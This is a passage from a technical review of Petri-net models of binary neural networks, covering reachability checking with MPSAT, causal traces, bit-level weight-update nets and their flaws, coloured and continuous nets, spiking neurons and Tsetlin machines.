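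MPSAT found the query for a wrong output unsatisfiable, which means that no reachable marking matches it. This alone would be weak evidence, because MPSAT would have returned the same result if a missing arc had stopped every run at the sum segment, before the net produced any output. Chan and colleagues therefore also ran the query for a correct output, which was satisfiable. This proves only that some run reaches the end, but the comparison with the software covers all four runs.

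They also checked that the net is 1-safe. Each of these three checks took less than 0.1 seconds. A short argument also proves 1-safeness for nets of this design without a computer. On any route through the net, such as the one from the first input through neuron 1 to the output, every transition takes one token from the route and puts one back. So once the loader has put a token at the start, the route always holds exactly one, as long as the loader waits for the run to end before it loads another input. Every place in the calculation is on such a route, so none can hold two tokens. The argument also proves that a neuron can't have two different sums at once, which 1-safeness alone would allow because the tokens could be in different places.

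### How MPSAT searches for a marking

A query can be answered by listing every reachable marking, but concurrency makes the list long even for a single input. Suppose the arcs impose only the order that the arithmetic requires. Each hidden neuron can then be at any of seven stages: no product calculated, only the first, only the second, both, the sum, the activation, or the final product. The two neurons progress independently, which gives 7 × 7 = 49 markings. The output neuron adds two more, so twelve calculations produce 51 markings.

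MPSAT avoids the list by working with an unfolding, a second net that records how each token was produced. The program builds the unfolding from the initial marking. Whenever a transition could fire, the program adds a new copy of that transition, called an event, and new copies of the places it would fill. It never merges a new copy with an old one, so each copied place has at most one event that can fill it. If the original net can run forever, its unfolding is infinite, but a suitable finite part still covers every reachable marking.

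Esparza and Heljanko (2008), in *Unfoldings*, define three relations, exactly one of which holds between any two events in an unfolding. Two events are causally related if a path of arcs leads from one to the other, as from a product to its sum. They are in conflict if their histories require different choices at the same place, such as loading −1 and loading +1 for the same input. Otherwise they are concurrent, like the two sign calculations in the hidden layer.

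A set of events can occur together in a run if it contains every cause of each of its members and no two members are in conflict. Such a set is a configuration. The definition translates directly into logic, with a true-or-false variable for each event:

- if an event is true, the events that filled its input places are also true;
- two events that would take the same token are not both true;
- a copied place holds a token if the event that fills it is true and every event that would empty it is false.

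The query becomes one more condition on these places. A SAT solver then looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. Workcraft's *MPSat command line options* lists two solvers, zChaff and MiniSat, and MPSAT normally chooses between them. If the solver finds such values, the events set to true form a configuration that leads to the queried marking, and arranging them in a permitted order gives a firing sequence. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the marking is unreachable.

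The unfolding saves space by leaving concurrent events unordered. One of Esparza and Heljanko's examples has five components that mostly act independently. It has 24 reachable states, but its unfolding has five events. Each extra component doubles the number of states and adds one event. There is no similar saving for choices, and different inputs to a neural network are choices. The unfolding has to keep their histories separate until the tool can establish that it has already covered the markings they lead to.

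A standard unfolding treats a read arc as taking a token and putting it back, so if k transitions read the same token, it distinguishes all k! possible orders. MPSAT has an option that gives each reading transition its own copy of the place, which can make the unfolding much smaller. This would matter in a network where hundreds of neurons read the same input.

### Comparing two runs

Chan and colleagues use firing sequences to explain why changing one input changes the output. When x₁ = −1, changing x₂ from −1 to +1 changes the output from −1 to +1. The table shows the results of the twelve calculations before and after the change.

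| Calculation | Inputs −1, −1 | Inputs −1, +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1: x₁ × weight | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron 1: x₂ × weight | −1 | +1 |
| Neuron 1: sum | 0 | +2 |
| Neuron 1: activation | +1 | +1 |
| Neuron 1: activation × output weight | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: x₁ × weight | −1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: x₂ × weight | +1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: sum | 0 | −2 |
| Neuron 2: activation | +1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2: activation × output weight | −1 | +1 |
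| Output neuron: sum | −2 | 0 |
| Output neuron: sign | −1 | +1 |

The change affects both hidden neurons. In neuron 1 the sum rises from 0 to +2, but its sign stays +1, so the change goes no further. In neuron 2 the sum falls from 0 to −2, which changes the activation and then the output. Chan and colleagues conclude that the decision changed in neuron 2. To find this, an analyst has to look for differences that persist to the output, because the products with x₂, where the two sequences first differ, change in both neurons.

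The conclusion depends on the tie rule. If Sign(0) were −1, neuron 1 would change from −1 to +1 while neuron 2 stayed at −1, and the same comparison would identify neuron 1. A misprint in the definition could therefore mislead someone about the mechanism as well as the output.

Research on causality offers a stricter test of whether a neuron is responsible for a decision. In an intervention, the experimenter sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its inputs, and recomputes everything that depends on it. With the inputs −1 and +1, forcing neuron 2's activation to +1 changes the output to −1, whereas forcing neuron 1's activation to −1 leaves the output at +1, which agrees with the trace. With the inputs −1 and −1, however, forcing either neuron's activation to −1 changes the output to +1, so both neurons matter for that decision. The comparison picks out neuron 2 only because the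 analyst changed x₂, and it would have picked out neuron 1 if the analyst had changed x₁ instead.

In larger networks, one neuron may compensate for a change in another, so a simple intervention can fail to reveal a cause. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) handles this with Joseph Halpern's 2015 definition of actual cause, which lets the analyst hold some other variables at their values from the actual run so that they don't mask the effect. Neither this test nor a simple intervention requires a Petri net, although an analyst could use a Petri net for both by moving a token by hand between two activation places.

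### Whether a constraint solver can show the same thing

A SAT or SMT solver can also make the comparison above, so Chan and colleagues' criticism that such verifiers reveal only whether a property holds is incorrect here. If true stands for +1, the exclusive-or network can be written as the three conditions h₁ ↔ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂), h₂ ↔ (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂) and y ↔ ¬(h₁ ∧ h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the hidden activations and y is the output. When both inputs are false, the only solution has h₁ and h₂ true and y false. When x₂ becomes true, h₁ stays true, h₂ becomes false and y becomes true. Comparing the two solutions identifies neuron 2, as the firing sequences do. An engineer who also wants the products and sums can add variables for them. A short program that runs the network and prints every intermediate value would give the same information without a solver.

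When a property holds, neither method produces a run to show. The solver finds that no assignment violates the property, and MPSAT finds that no reachable marking does. MPSAT itself uses a SAT solver, so a Petri net tool is unlikely to provide information that no constraint solver could represent.

A better version of Chan and colleagues' argument is that the three conditions are equivalences, so a solver can use them in either direction. For example, it can deduce from y being false that h₁ and h₂ are true, although the output did not cause the hidden activations. Unlike these conditions, the arcs of a Petri net have a direction. Verifiers may also simplify a formula and eliminate intermediate variables before solving it, which would make their raw output a poor explanation.

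But keeping the direction takes little extra work. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) pairs each neuron's variable with the expression that determines it, which records the causal direction and still lets SAT and SMT solvers work on the formulas. The paper applies this to networks that classify MNIST digits, with up to 128 hidden neurons. The largest network, which used weights of −1, 0 and +1, classified 92% of test images correctly. To explain the classification of an image, the solvers searched for a set of pixels that guarantees the classification whatever the other pixels are, and that no longer does so if any member is left out. For exclusive or, such a set always contains both inputs, since neither determines the output alone. An explanation found this way never contains a completely irrelevant pixel, whereas Kar and colleagues show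 that a SHAP explanation can.

In future work, Chan and colleagues want to use causal traces to find where two trained networks diverge, a question they say constraint-based verifiers cannot express. Yet an engineer can write both networks into one formula with shared inputs and ask for an input on which their first layers agree and their second layers differ. Deciding which neurons to compare is harder. Swapping the two hidden neurons of the exclusive-or network, along with their weights, leaves its output unchanged for every input. But for the inputs −1 and +1, comparing the traces before and after the swap would show a difference in every sum and activation of the hidden layer. Two separately trained networks may well differ in this way, and neither Petri nets nor formulas automatically identify which neurons correspond.

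### What order and concurrency add

Unlike a list of values, a firing sequence also contains an order. If the arcs impose only the order that the arithmetic requires, the twelve calculations of a run can occur in 2 × 2 × 252 = 1,008 different orders. Each of the two hidden neurons can calculate its two products in either order, and the five steps of one neuron can interleave with the five steps of the other in 252 ways. Esparza and Heljanko prove that all the orders of one finite configuration lead to the same marking. The order in a trace therefore has no effect on the output, and MPSAT can print the configuration instead.

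The necessary part of the order, such as products before sums, is the same in every run of a feed-forward network because it depends on the connections between neurons, which anyone with the network's file already knows. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) makes a similar point about interventions. Intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to every neuron downstream, so it only reproduces the network's architecture. For a trained feed-forward network, the values and the architecture together contain everything in the causal trace. The trace can still be a convenient way to present them. An engineer can replay it step by step in Workcraft, where a mistake in the encoding may be easier to spot than in a long formula. Analysts currently have to do the comparison by hand, one pair of inputs at a time, and Chan and colleagues want to automate it.

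The order of signals matters in systems whose state persists from one step to the next. Kar and colleagues chose spiking networks partly for this reason, since the causal dependencies in an ordinary binary network do not extend over time. Their neurons add up incoming signals over several time steps, fire when the total reaches a threshold, and then reset to zero. Consider such a neuron with a threshold of 1 and two inputs, A with a weight of +1 and B with a weight of −1. If a signal arrives from A and then one from B, the total reaches 1 at the first step and the neuron fires. If B comes first, the total goes to −1 and then to 0, and the neuron does not fire. An explanation of the neuron's behavior therefore has to include the order of its inputs.

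Hardware without a common clock is another such case, and Newcastle researchers have long used Petri nets in this field. *Synthesis of Asynchronous Hardware from Petri Nets*, by Carmona, Cortadella and colleagues, describes a circuit that averages each data item with the one before it. One latch stores the current item and another stores the previous one. An arc in the Petri net prevents the first latch from accepting new data until the second has captured the old item. Without this arc, the circuit could overwrite the old item before it was captured and output a wrong average, even if the adder worked correctly. Checking the order of events could reveal this fault, which would not show up in a formula for the average of two numbers.

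A binary network on a chip of this kind would face the same danger. The exclusive-or net models only the arithmetic, so a designer would have to add the latches and the signals that coordinate them before a reachability check could find a timing fault in the chip.

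## Adding the training process to the Petri net

In the net described so far, the weights are constants set by training done elsewhere. The net in the February 2026 paper by Tarraf and colleagues also learns the weights. The neural network has the same shape, but each of its six weights is now a 32-bit number that can change after every example.

A cycle starts when the loader selects one of the four input pairs and its target output, y. The net runs inference, calculates the error and the direction to move each weight, and updates all six weights concurrently. The next pair can load only after all six updates have finished. An epoch is one pass through the four pairs, always in the same order.

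### From an output to a gradient

Tarraf and colleagues measure the error with the hinge loss,

L = max(0, 1 − yz)

where z is the output neuron's pre-activation. Since y is ±1 and z is −2, 0 or +2, the loss is 0 when z = 2y, 1 when z = 0, and 3 when z = −2y. The slope of the loss with respect to z is −y if yz < 1 and 0 otherwise, so an example with zero loss changes nothing.

The chain rule of calculus turns this slope into a gradient for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Let v be the binary weight from a hidden neuron to the output neuron, a the hidden neuron's activation, and w the binary weight on one of its inputs x. The gradients are

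- for v: (slope of L) × a
- for w: (slope of L) × v × x

The slope of L is −1, 0 or +1 and the other factors are ±1, so every gradient is −1, 0 or +1. The formula for w treats the hidden neuron's sign function as if its slope were always 1. Courbariaux and colleagues set that slope to 0 when the function's input was outside the range −1 to 1, and found that performance was significantly worse without this change.

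The straight-through estimator passes each gradient g on to the 32-bit weight W behind the binary weight if W lies between −1 and 1, and otherwise replaces it with 0. The update is then

W_new = W − ηg

where η is the learning rate, which the net picks once per run from the nine values 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9.

Under these rules, a weight that moves outside the range from −1 to 1 can never return, because its gradient is 0 from then on. Courbariaux and colleagues avoided this problem by clipping each weight back into the range after every update, but Tarraf and colleagues don't describe doing so.

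The learning rates are also large for weights of this size. Suppose the six weights each have magnitude 0.5 and the signs from the worked example above, so that the network computes exclusive or. For the inputs −1 and +1, the output is correct, but z is 0, so the loss is 1 and the weights still move. With η = 0.6, three of them change sign, while the other three move to ±1.1 and freeze. The two hidden neurons now have the same input weights and opposite output weights, so z is 0 for every input. After a single update on an example it had classified correctly, the network always outputs +1 and is wrong for two of the four pairs.

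### Subtraction with tokens

A Petri net has no built-in arithmetic, so the designers had to build W − ηg from places and transitions. A 32-bit floating-point number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. If the exponent bits encode the number E and the mantissa bits are m, the value is normally ±1.m × 2^(E−127). The format does not store the leading 1. In the net, each bit has one place for 0 and one for 1.

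If W = 0.375, η = 0.5 and g = +1, the net has to subtract J = ηg = 0.5 from W and should get −0.125. In binary, W is 1.1 × 2⁻² and J is 1.0 × 2⁻¹.

1. **Comparison.** The net always subtracts the smaller magnitude from the larger, so it needs to know which is larger, and this also helps to determine the sign of the result. It compares the two numbers bit by bit, starting with the exponent, and the first difference decides. Here J is larger and both numbers are positive, so the result is negative.
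2. **Alignment.** Digits can be subtracted column by column only if each column stands for the same power of two. The net therefore shifts W's mantissa two places to the right and J's one place, which gives 0.011 and 0.100. A queue of tokens counts the shifts, and within each shift the bits move one after another so that the net stays 1-safe.
3. **Subtraction with carrying.** In the rightmost column, 0 − 1 is impossible, so the net adds 2 to the upper digit and carries 1 to the lower digit of the next column. This continues leftwards and gives 0.001. If W and J had opposite signs, the net would add the magnitudes instead.
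4. **Normalisation.** The format requires a leading 1, so the net shifts 0.001 three places to the left and subtracts 3 from 127 to get the new exponent field, 124. The stored result is −1.0 × 2⁻³ = −0.125, and the binary weight changes from +1 to −1.

A processor does all this in one instruction, but the net needs separate transitions for the possible bit values at every position, as well as the shifting machinery. To limit its size, Tarraf and colleagues fixed the highest exponent bit at 0, which keeps every weight strictly between −2 and 2. They also kept only 24 extra bits below the mantissa and discarded anything shifted beyond those. They chose plain gradient descent because optimisers such as Adam, which keep moving averages, would need more places. They describe no final rounding step.

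### Where the 92,211 elements are

The later inference-only net has 66 places and 60 transitions. The training net has 8,243 places, 12,598 transitions and 71,370 arcs, and almost all of them are used for the 32-bit weights.

| Part of the net | Elements per weight | Elements for six weights | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight update | 13,810 | 82,860 | 89.9% |
| Storing and binarising the weight | 694 | 4,164 | 4.5% |
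| Straight-through estimator | 510 | 3,060 | 3.3% |
| Everything else | – | 2,127 | 2.3% |

Even testing whether W lies between −1 and 1 takes 31 transitions. That number fits a design with seven transitions for magnitudes below 1 (one for each exponent bit that might be 0), one for exactly 1, and 23 for magnitudes above 1 (one for each mantissa bit that might be 1).

Much of the arithmetic may be unnecessary for this learning rule. Every gradient is −1, 0 or +1 and η stays the same throughout a run, so each update either leaves a weight unchanged or moves it by exactly η. Apart from rounding, a weight's possible values are therefore spaced η apart, and it stops changing once it leaves the range from −1 to 1. This gives at most six possible values with η = 0.6 and at most 23 with η = 0.1. A net with one place for each value could update a weight using at most a few hundred elements. This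 would also work for a wider hidden layer with one output neuron, but not for an optimiser whose step size varies. Courbariaux and colleagues needed finely graded weights because their training averaged out many small, noisy steps, which is not the case with steps of 0.6.

In November, Chan and colleagues left training to future work and wrote that changing weights would require "a dynamically changing PN". Yet the February net has a fixed structure and only its tokens change, so a changing structure isn't strictly necessary.

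### Which properties a tool proved

Tarraf and colleagues report that the model passed every verification check. Their own list of methods shows that the evidence varies a good deal.

| Property | Method |
|---|---|
| No place can hold two tokens | Workcraft's default check |
| The net never deadlocks | MPSAT |
| Tokens pass correctly between segments | Simulation |
| Steps occur in causal order | Simulation |
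| Whether the net can return to earlier markings | Simulation and design choice |
| Binarisation finishes before later steps use the weight | Extra places built into the segments |
| Segments combine correctly | Mathematical equations |

Only the first two entries rest on an automated check of the net. According to the help pages of the Workcraft editor, simulation is a separate tool in which the user fires enabled transitions and steps through the resulting trace. A simulation follows one run at a time. Each of the six weights has 31 bits that can vary, so training can start from 2¹⁸⁶ (about 10⁵⁶) combinations of weights, and simulation can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

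The tool-based results are also easier to assess for single segments than for the whole net. The team split the most complex segments into smaller pieces, checked those, and then rechecked the larger assemblies. Rechecking is essential because two segments that never deadlock alone can deadlock together if each waits for a token from the other. The paper doesn't give a running time or number of states for the full model, so it is hard to judge how well MPSAT handled a net of this size.

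More importantly, neither automated check tests whether the net calculates correctly. A net that calculates 0.375 − 0.5 as +0.125 can still be 1-safe and free of deadlock. The inference net with the wrong tie rule gives the wrong output every time, yet it is 1-safe and finishes each run. Showing that a net computes the intended function, which is called functional correctness, therefore requires separate evidence. Chan and colleagues checked the inference net on all four inputs. For the training net, the main evidence is a comparison with an ordinary program.

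### A hundred epochs against the reference

For this comparison, the team attached a second Petri net that records the weights, bit by bit, before and after each update, along with the predictions, losses and gradients. They also added a place with 100 tokens to stop the run after 100 epochs. The simulated net therefore differs slightly from the one they had verified, because it is no longer 1-safe and it stops by design. The simulator set the initial weights by firing transitions at random, and the team gave the reference program the same starting values. The learning rate was 0.6.

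The two running averages of the loss began together and separated at around epoch 3. After epoch 15, the Petri net's loss rose gradually towards the reference's but was still roughly 10% lower at the end. Tarraf and colleagues conclude that inference was correct at the start and that the discrepancy came from the weight-update mechanism. In their conclusion, they nevertheless say the comparison confirmed similar behaviour.

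Calling the results "similar" is too generous for a translation. Both versions had the same starting weights, examples and learning rate, so a faithful net would have produced the same loss for every example. A lower loss is as much a discrepancy as a higher one, and it doesn't show that the net learned better. For any fixed set of binary weights, the lowest possible average loss over the four pairs is 0.5, because no single hidden neuron can compute exclusive or and z therefore can't be right by the full margin for every pair. Of the 64 possible settings of the six binary weights, 12 reach this minimum. Two of them compute exclusive or, eight get three pairs right, and two get only two right. The paper reports the loss but not the accuracy.

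The restriction of the weights to values between −2 and 2 cannot be the cause. Only weights with a magnitude of at most 1 can change, and they change by at most 0.9, so no weight could reach 2 even without the restriction.

A more likely cause is the treatment of zero. When a subtraction gives exactly zero, shifting cannot produce a leading 1, so the net records zero shifts and skips normalisation. According to the paper, the new exponent field is 127 minus the number of shifts, which in this case is 127. With an all-zero mantissa, that exponent encodes 1.0, whereas zero needs an exponent field of 0. Unless the model has a correction that the paper leaves out, a weight that should become 0 becomes +1 or −1.

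The simulator sets the initial weights bit by bit. If each free exponent bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, roughly 60% of the weights start with a magnitude below 10⁻¹⁴. Such a weight is lost to rounding when the net adds or subtracts 0.6, and reversing that step then gives exactly zero. Exact zeros would be very rare if the initial weights were spread evenly between −2 and 2.

In this example, all six weights start at +10⁻²⁰. The two hidden neurons then stay identical, so we can describe the whole network with two input weights, w₁ and w₂, and one output weight, v. The table follows the paper's update rules and assumes the net gives the faulty zero a positive sign.

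| After | Reference: w₁, w₂, v | Petri net: w₁, w₂, v |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1, fourth pair | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 |
| Epoch 2, second pair | 0, −1.2, 0 | 1, −1.2, 1 |
| Epoch 2, fourth pair | −0.6, −1.2, −0.6 | 0.4, −1.2, 0.4 |

The signs agree until the last row, because Sign(0) is +1. On the first pair of epoch 3, the reference's loss is 0 and the net's is 3. This matches the timing in the published comparison, although here the net's loss is initially higher. The paper doesn't list its starting weights, so the example shows only that the fault could have appeared this early.

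The missing rounding step could have a similar effect. Suppose a weight starts at −10⁻¹⁰, increases by 0.6 and then decreases by 0.6. A program that uses 32-bit numbers and rounds to the nearest value ends at 0, which binarises to +1. If the net cuts off the surplus bits instead, it ends at −2⁻²⁴, which binarises to −1.

Errors this small can matter in ordinary networks too. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of identical networks under identical conditions and found that a tiny change to a single weight early in training reliably made them diverge. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021), changing one weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows caused about as much variation in performance as any other source of randomness. Binary networks are less sensitive in one respect, since inference uses only the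 signs of the weights. A small error has no effect until it puts a weight on the wrong side of 0, or of the limits at −1 and 1. With constant step sizes, however, weights that start near zero keep returning to it.

The paper reports only the loss curves, but the recording net stored every bit of every weight. The team could probably settle the question by finding the first update at which a bit differs from the reference and checking which rule produced it.

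### Checking the update itself

A better test would treat the weight update as a function and check it separately. Its inputs are a weight with 2³¹ possible values and a step J with 18 possible non-zero values. An ordinary program that follows the segment's rules could check all of the roughly 39 billion combinations in hours. The program would check the rules and not the net as drawn, but it would catch the mistake with zero immediately. If the other segments are also correct and tokens reach them in the right order, the whole training run is correct by induction, because the net and the reference have the same weights after an example whenever they have the same weights before it.

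In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) take a related approach using Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They define 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit, including signed zeros and rounding, and prove that its core operations give the same results as exact arithmetic followed by rounding, as long as no value overflows or becomes undefined. They also prove that their gradient procedure gives the true derivative for every network built from operations whose own derivatives are correct. The bit-level arithmetic is slow here too, with one stage of training a controller taking about 1,212 seconds, against 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

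The gradient theorem would not cover a binary network directly, because the straight-through estimator by design does not use the true derivative of the sign function. A proof about binary training can therefore show that a net follows the chosen update rule exactly, but not that the rule moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

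## Petri nets with richer tokens, and models of the surrounding system

About nine tenths of the elements in the February 2026 training net exist to update six weights bit by bit. Designers can avoid this by letting a token carry a number and a transition run a line of code. A handful of places and transitions can then represent a network with real-valued weights. But this moves the arithmetic from the graph into the code, where an analysis of places and arcs cannot check it.

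### A neuron as a coloured Petri net

In a coloured Petri net, each token has a data value, called its colour, which may be a number, a list or a matrix. Expressions on the arcs compute the values of new tokens. A transition may also have a guard, a condition that the token values must meet before the transition can fire.

People were building neurons from Petri nets long before the Newcastle papers. *Neuron Type Processor Modeling Using Timed Petri Net* (Habib and Newcomb, 1990) modelled a digital neuron by connecting standard subnets, whose number depended on the number of inputs. *Petri net models of fuzzy neural networks* (Ahson, 1995) modelled layered nets that could learn. In *Redes de Petri Coloridas Para Representação do Conhecimento e Aprendizado* (2023), a doctoral thesis from the Federal University of Ceará in Brazil, Albuquerque objects that these early models only showed where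 the sum and the threshold belonged, without computing them. A coloured net that Koriem published in 2001 represented exclusive or, but it had no learning rule and needed a new graph for every dataset.

Albuquerque's Petri net model of a neuron has three inputs, eight places and three transitions. The first transition pairs each input with its weight, the second computes the weighted sum u, and the third applies the rule "if u < 0 then 0 else 1". A larger version also learns by subtracting the neuron's output from the desired output to get an error e, then adding e times each input to that input's weight, and e to the bias.

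The first test was a toy problem with eight rows of three bits, in which the correct label always equals the second bit. The weights and bias start at zero. If the rows arrive in counting order, from 000 to 111, the rule makes five corrections:

| Row | Output | Label | Weights afterwards | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | −1, 1, 0 | −1 |
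| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0, 2, 0 | 0 |
| 000 (second pass) | 1 | 0 | 0, 2, 0 | −1 |

The neuron now computes 2x₂ − 1, which is negative exactly when the second bit is 0, so it classifies all eight rows correctly. Albuquerque's net, which draws the rows at random, reached zero error in four epochs.

If a programmer swaps the two terms of the subtraction, every correction goes in the wrong direction. Albuquerque's prose describes the terms the wrong way round, although the code is right. The swap leaves the places, transitions and arcs unchanged, so any analysis of the graph alone gives the same result for both nets. With the rows in the same order, however, the neuron in the swapped version always outputs 1, and its bias grows by 4 in every epoch.

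A tool that executes the code can tell them apart. CPN Tools, which Albuquerque used, runs the inscriptions as it explores the reachable markings of a coloured net. It could check all eight rows of bits this way. Real-valued inputs give infinitely many markings, so it could run the code on only some of them, which is ordinary testing. Such testing is still worth doing, as the thesis's plot of the trained neuron shows. The caption gives weights of 0.34, 0.22 and 0.87 and a bias of −0.82. A neuron with these values outputs the third bit instead of the second, and so misclassifies four of the eight rows.

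Albuquerque's largest model is a network with a hidden layer, trained by backpropagation. Its main page has four transitions, which load the data and then train, validate and test the network. The last three each expand into a subnet. A single token holds a whole matrix of weights, so adding a hidden neuron changes a token but not the graph.

Albuquerque trained this model on six public datasets: Iris (flowers), Wine, Dermatology, Wall-Following Robot Navigation, Cardiotocography (recordings of fetal heart rate) and Seismic-Bumps (tremors in mines). The thesis compares the model's learning curves with those of a conventional network in MATLAB. Like the Newcastle team's comparison with a reference program, this is evidence that the code works on the data tested, but for much larger networks. The Petri net adds little to that evidence.

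### Guarantees that survive the richer tokens

Some properties of a net depend only on its arcs, so they hold whatever the tokens carry. Jia, Mitani and Yang propose Typed Petri Nets, in which each place accepts data of a stated type, such as a tensor (an array of numbers) of a certain shape, and each transition has an assigned computation. They show how to represent convolutional layers, networks with several branches, and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and combine it with the output.

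In such a net, a skip connection has one transition that copies the input to two branches and another that adds their outputs. The arcs ensure that the addition happens only when each branch has supplied a token, and the types ensure that the two arrays have compatible shapes. Neither the arcs nor the types would reveal a wrong weight, because it has the same type as the right one. Jia and colleagues present formal verification as a direction for future research.

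*Neural Petri flows for chemical reactions* (2026) gets a stronger guarantee from the same principle. A neural network decides how fast each reaction should run, but a continuous Petri net, whose places can hold fractions of a token, carries the reactions out. Let mₚ be the amount in place p, and let dₜ be the amount of reaction t that the network demands in one step. The load on a place is the total demand on it divided by what it holds:

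xₚ = (1/mₚ) × Σₜ W(p,t) dₜ

The net then scales every reaction down according to its scarcest ingredient:

vₜ = dₜ × min φ(xₚ), where φ(x) = (1 − e^(−x))/x

The minimum runs over the reaction's input places, and vₜ is how much of the reaction actually occurs. The new marking is m + Cv, where C lists how much each reaction changes each place.

No place can go negative, because the reactions together take at most φ(xₚ) times the total demand xₚmₚ from place p. This amount equals mₚ(1 − e^(−xₚ)), which is always less than mₚ. Conservation follows from the arcs, because if every reaction leaves a given weighted total of the places unchanged, any mixture of reactions does too.

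Murata's reaction, 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O, illustrates this. Suppose the net again starts with 2 units each of hydrogen and oxygen. If the network outputs a demand of 1 unit of the reaction, the loads are 1 and 0.5, so the amount that occurs is φ(1) ≈ 0.63. This leaves about 0.74 units of hydrogen, 1.37 of oxygen and 1.26 of water. Hydrogen and water still add up to 2, as conservation requires. If a badly trained network output a demand of 100 units, the net would use almost all of the hydrogen and no more.

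The guarantee therefore holds for every set of weights, including bad ones, and nobody has to examine the network to obtain it. But it does not ensure that the reaction runs at the right speed, which the network has to learn.

### Timing guarantees for a spiking neuron

Spiking networks, whose output depends on when signals arrive, need a model that includes time. daCunha, Pena and Turqueti (2026), in *Petri Net Description of Biological Neural Circuits for Fast Hardware Prototyping*, describe a "Petri neuron" with five places and five transitions. It imitates the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard spiking model in which accumulated charge gradually leaks away. The transitions work as follows:

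- *Input* adds tokens to an accumulator, whose token count stands for the neuron's voltage.
- *Leak* removes one token from the accumulator at regular intervals.
- *Spike* fires when the accumulator holds at least θ tokens. It empties the accumulator, takes the token from *ready*, and puts one token in *recovering* and one in a place for the outgoing spike.
- *Propagate* passes the spike on after a delay.
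- *Recover* moves the token from *recovering* back to *ready*.

The places *ready* and *recovering* always hold exactly one token between them, for the same reason that the machine in the first example was always either idle or busy. The accumulator stores information as a number of tokens, which can exceed one, so the net is not 1-safe.

If w tokens arrive every T milliseconds and one leaks away every T_leak milliseconds, daCunha and colleagues calculate the longest time to a spike as

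T(θ + w) / (w − T/T_leak)

The paper's rules for imitating a given biological neuron set T_leak to the membrane's time constant divided by θ. For the paper's typical cortical neuron, with a time constant of 10 ms and θ = 5, this gives 2 ms. The paper prints 4 ms because it assigns each token twice the charge that its formula implies. A designer who copied these values would get a neuron that needs twice as much charge to fire, and the timing analysis would not reveal the error.

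With T_leak = 2 ms, T = 1 ms and w = 2, the formula gives a worst case of about 4.7 ms. A similar formula in the paper gives a best case of about 3.3 ms. But in this example the neuron fires earlier, at 3 ms, when six tokens have arrived and one has leaked away, leaving five in the accumulator. The paper derives both formulas by smoothing out the discrete steps, which evidently makes the best-case formula unreliable. Only the worst case matters for a deadline, and that formula holds in this example.

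On a real computer, the hardware and operating system add further delays. daCunha and colleagues measured timing errors over 10,000 trials on a Linux workstation and on a small microcontroller, and took the largest error as the bound. This is reasonable for the microcontroller, whose timer runs without an operating system. On the workstation, whose timing they describe as non-deterministic, a later delay could exceed any they measured. In three simulated circuits, including one in which neurons compete until a single winner remains, the worst response times matched the predictions. The match with biology is looser. At rates below 50 spikes per second, the Petri neuron's firing rate can differ from the continuous model's by up to 20%.

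### Tsetlin machines

Neural networks use arithmetic, which Petri nets handle badly. Another approach is to choose a learning method that needs hardly any. Granmo (2018), in *The Tsetlin Machine*, proposed one that relies on AND, OR and NOT operations and learns logical clauses instead of weights.

A clause is a list of conditions that must all be true. In a machine that classifies film reviews, a clause might require the word "truly" and the absence of "depressive", "long" and "worst". Half of the clauses vote for a positive classification and half against, and the majority wins. The exclusive-or function needs two positive clauses for the input pairs that differ and two negative clauses for the pairs that are equal.

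Each clause has one automaton per possible condition, which determines whether the clause includes that condition. The automaton is a row of states, with "exclude" on one side of the middle and "include" on the other. Feedback moves it one state at a time, so reversing a settled decision takes several moves in the same direction. *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023) describes two kinds of feedback. One makes clauses whose vote agrees with an example's label match more such examples. The other makes the opposing clauses more selective, so that they produce fewer false alarms. The clauses that receive feedback are chosen at random.

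Such a machine suits a 1-safe Petri net. An automaton with four states needs four places and one token, and learning moves the token to a neighbouring place, without the bit-by-bit arithmetic that Tarraf and colleagues built to update a weight. In *Design of Event-Driven Tsetlin Machines Using Safe Petri Nets*, Chan, Wheeldon and colleagues (2024) modelled a complete machine this way, including its learning, and ran it for multiple epochs to measure its accuracy. They wanted to show engineers how the automata's initial states and the feedback lead to a decision.

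An ordinary Petri net has no probabilities, so it can represent the random feedback only as a free choice. A reachability check then covers every possible course of training but doesn't distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

The nets also become large. The four clauses for exclusive or each have four possible conditions (each input and its negation), so the machine has 16 automata. With four states each, the automata need 64 places and have 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) combinations of states. A machine with 500 clauses that reads MNIST images of 784 pixels has 784,000 automata, too many to draw by hand. In June 2026 the Newcastle group presented an automated framework for designing such nets. *ANIMATE* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) describes the framework as scalable. Automation removes the work of drawing, but the number of reachable markings depends on the machine, so it remains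 a problem for any tool that has to explore them.

### Proving a Tsetlin machine robust

To verify a trained machine, Przybysz and colleagues used a SAT solver rather than a Petri net. They wrote the clauses as a logical formula, with extra variables to count the votes. One such variable is true when at least j of the first i clauses are true, and a few simple rules link it to the variables for i − 1. The solver then looks for an input that differs from a given one in at most ε bits and is classified differently.

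The printed formula mishandles ties, much like the Newcastle group's definition of Sign. The paper defines a tied vote as negative, but the formula outputs true, meaning positive, whenever there are at least as many positive votes as negative ones. The theorem that the formula always matches the machine is therefore false for ties. The exclusive-or machine is unaffected because exactly one of its four clauses is true for any input, but a machine with hundreds of clauses could well have ties.

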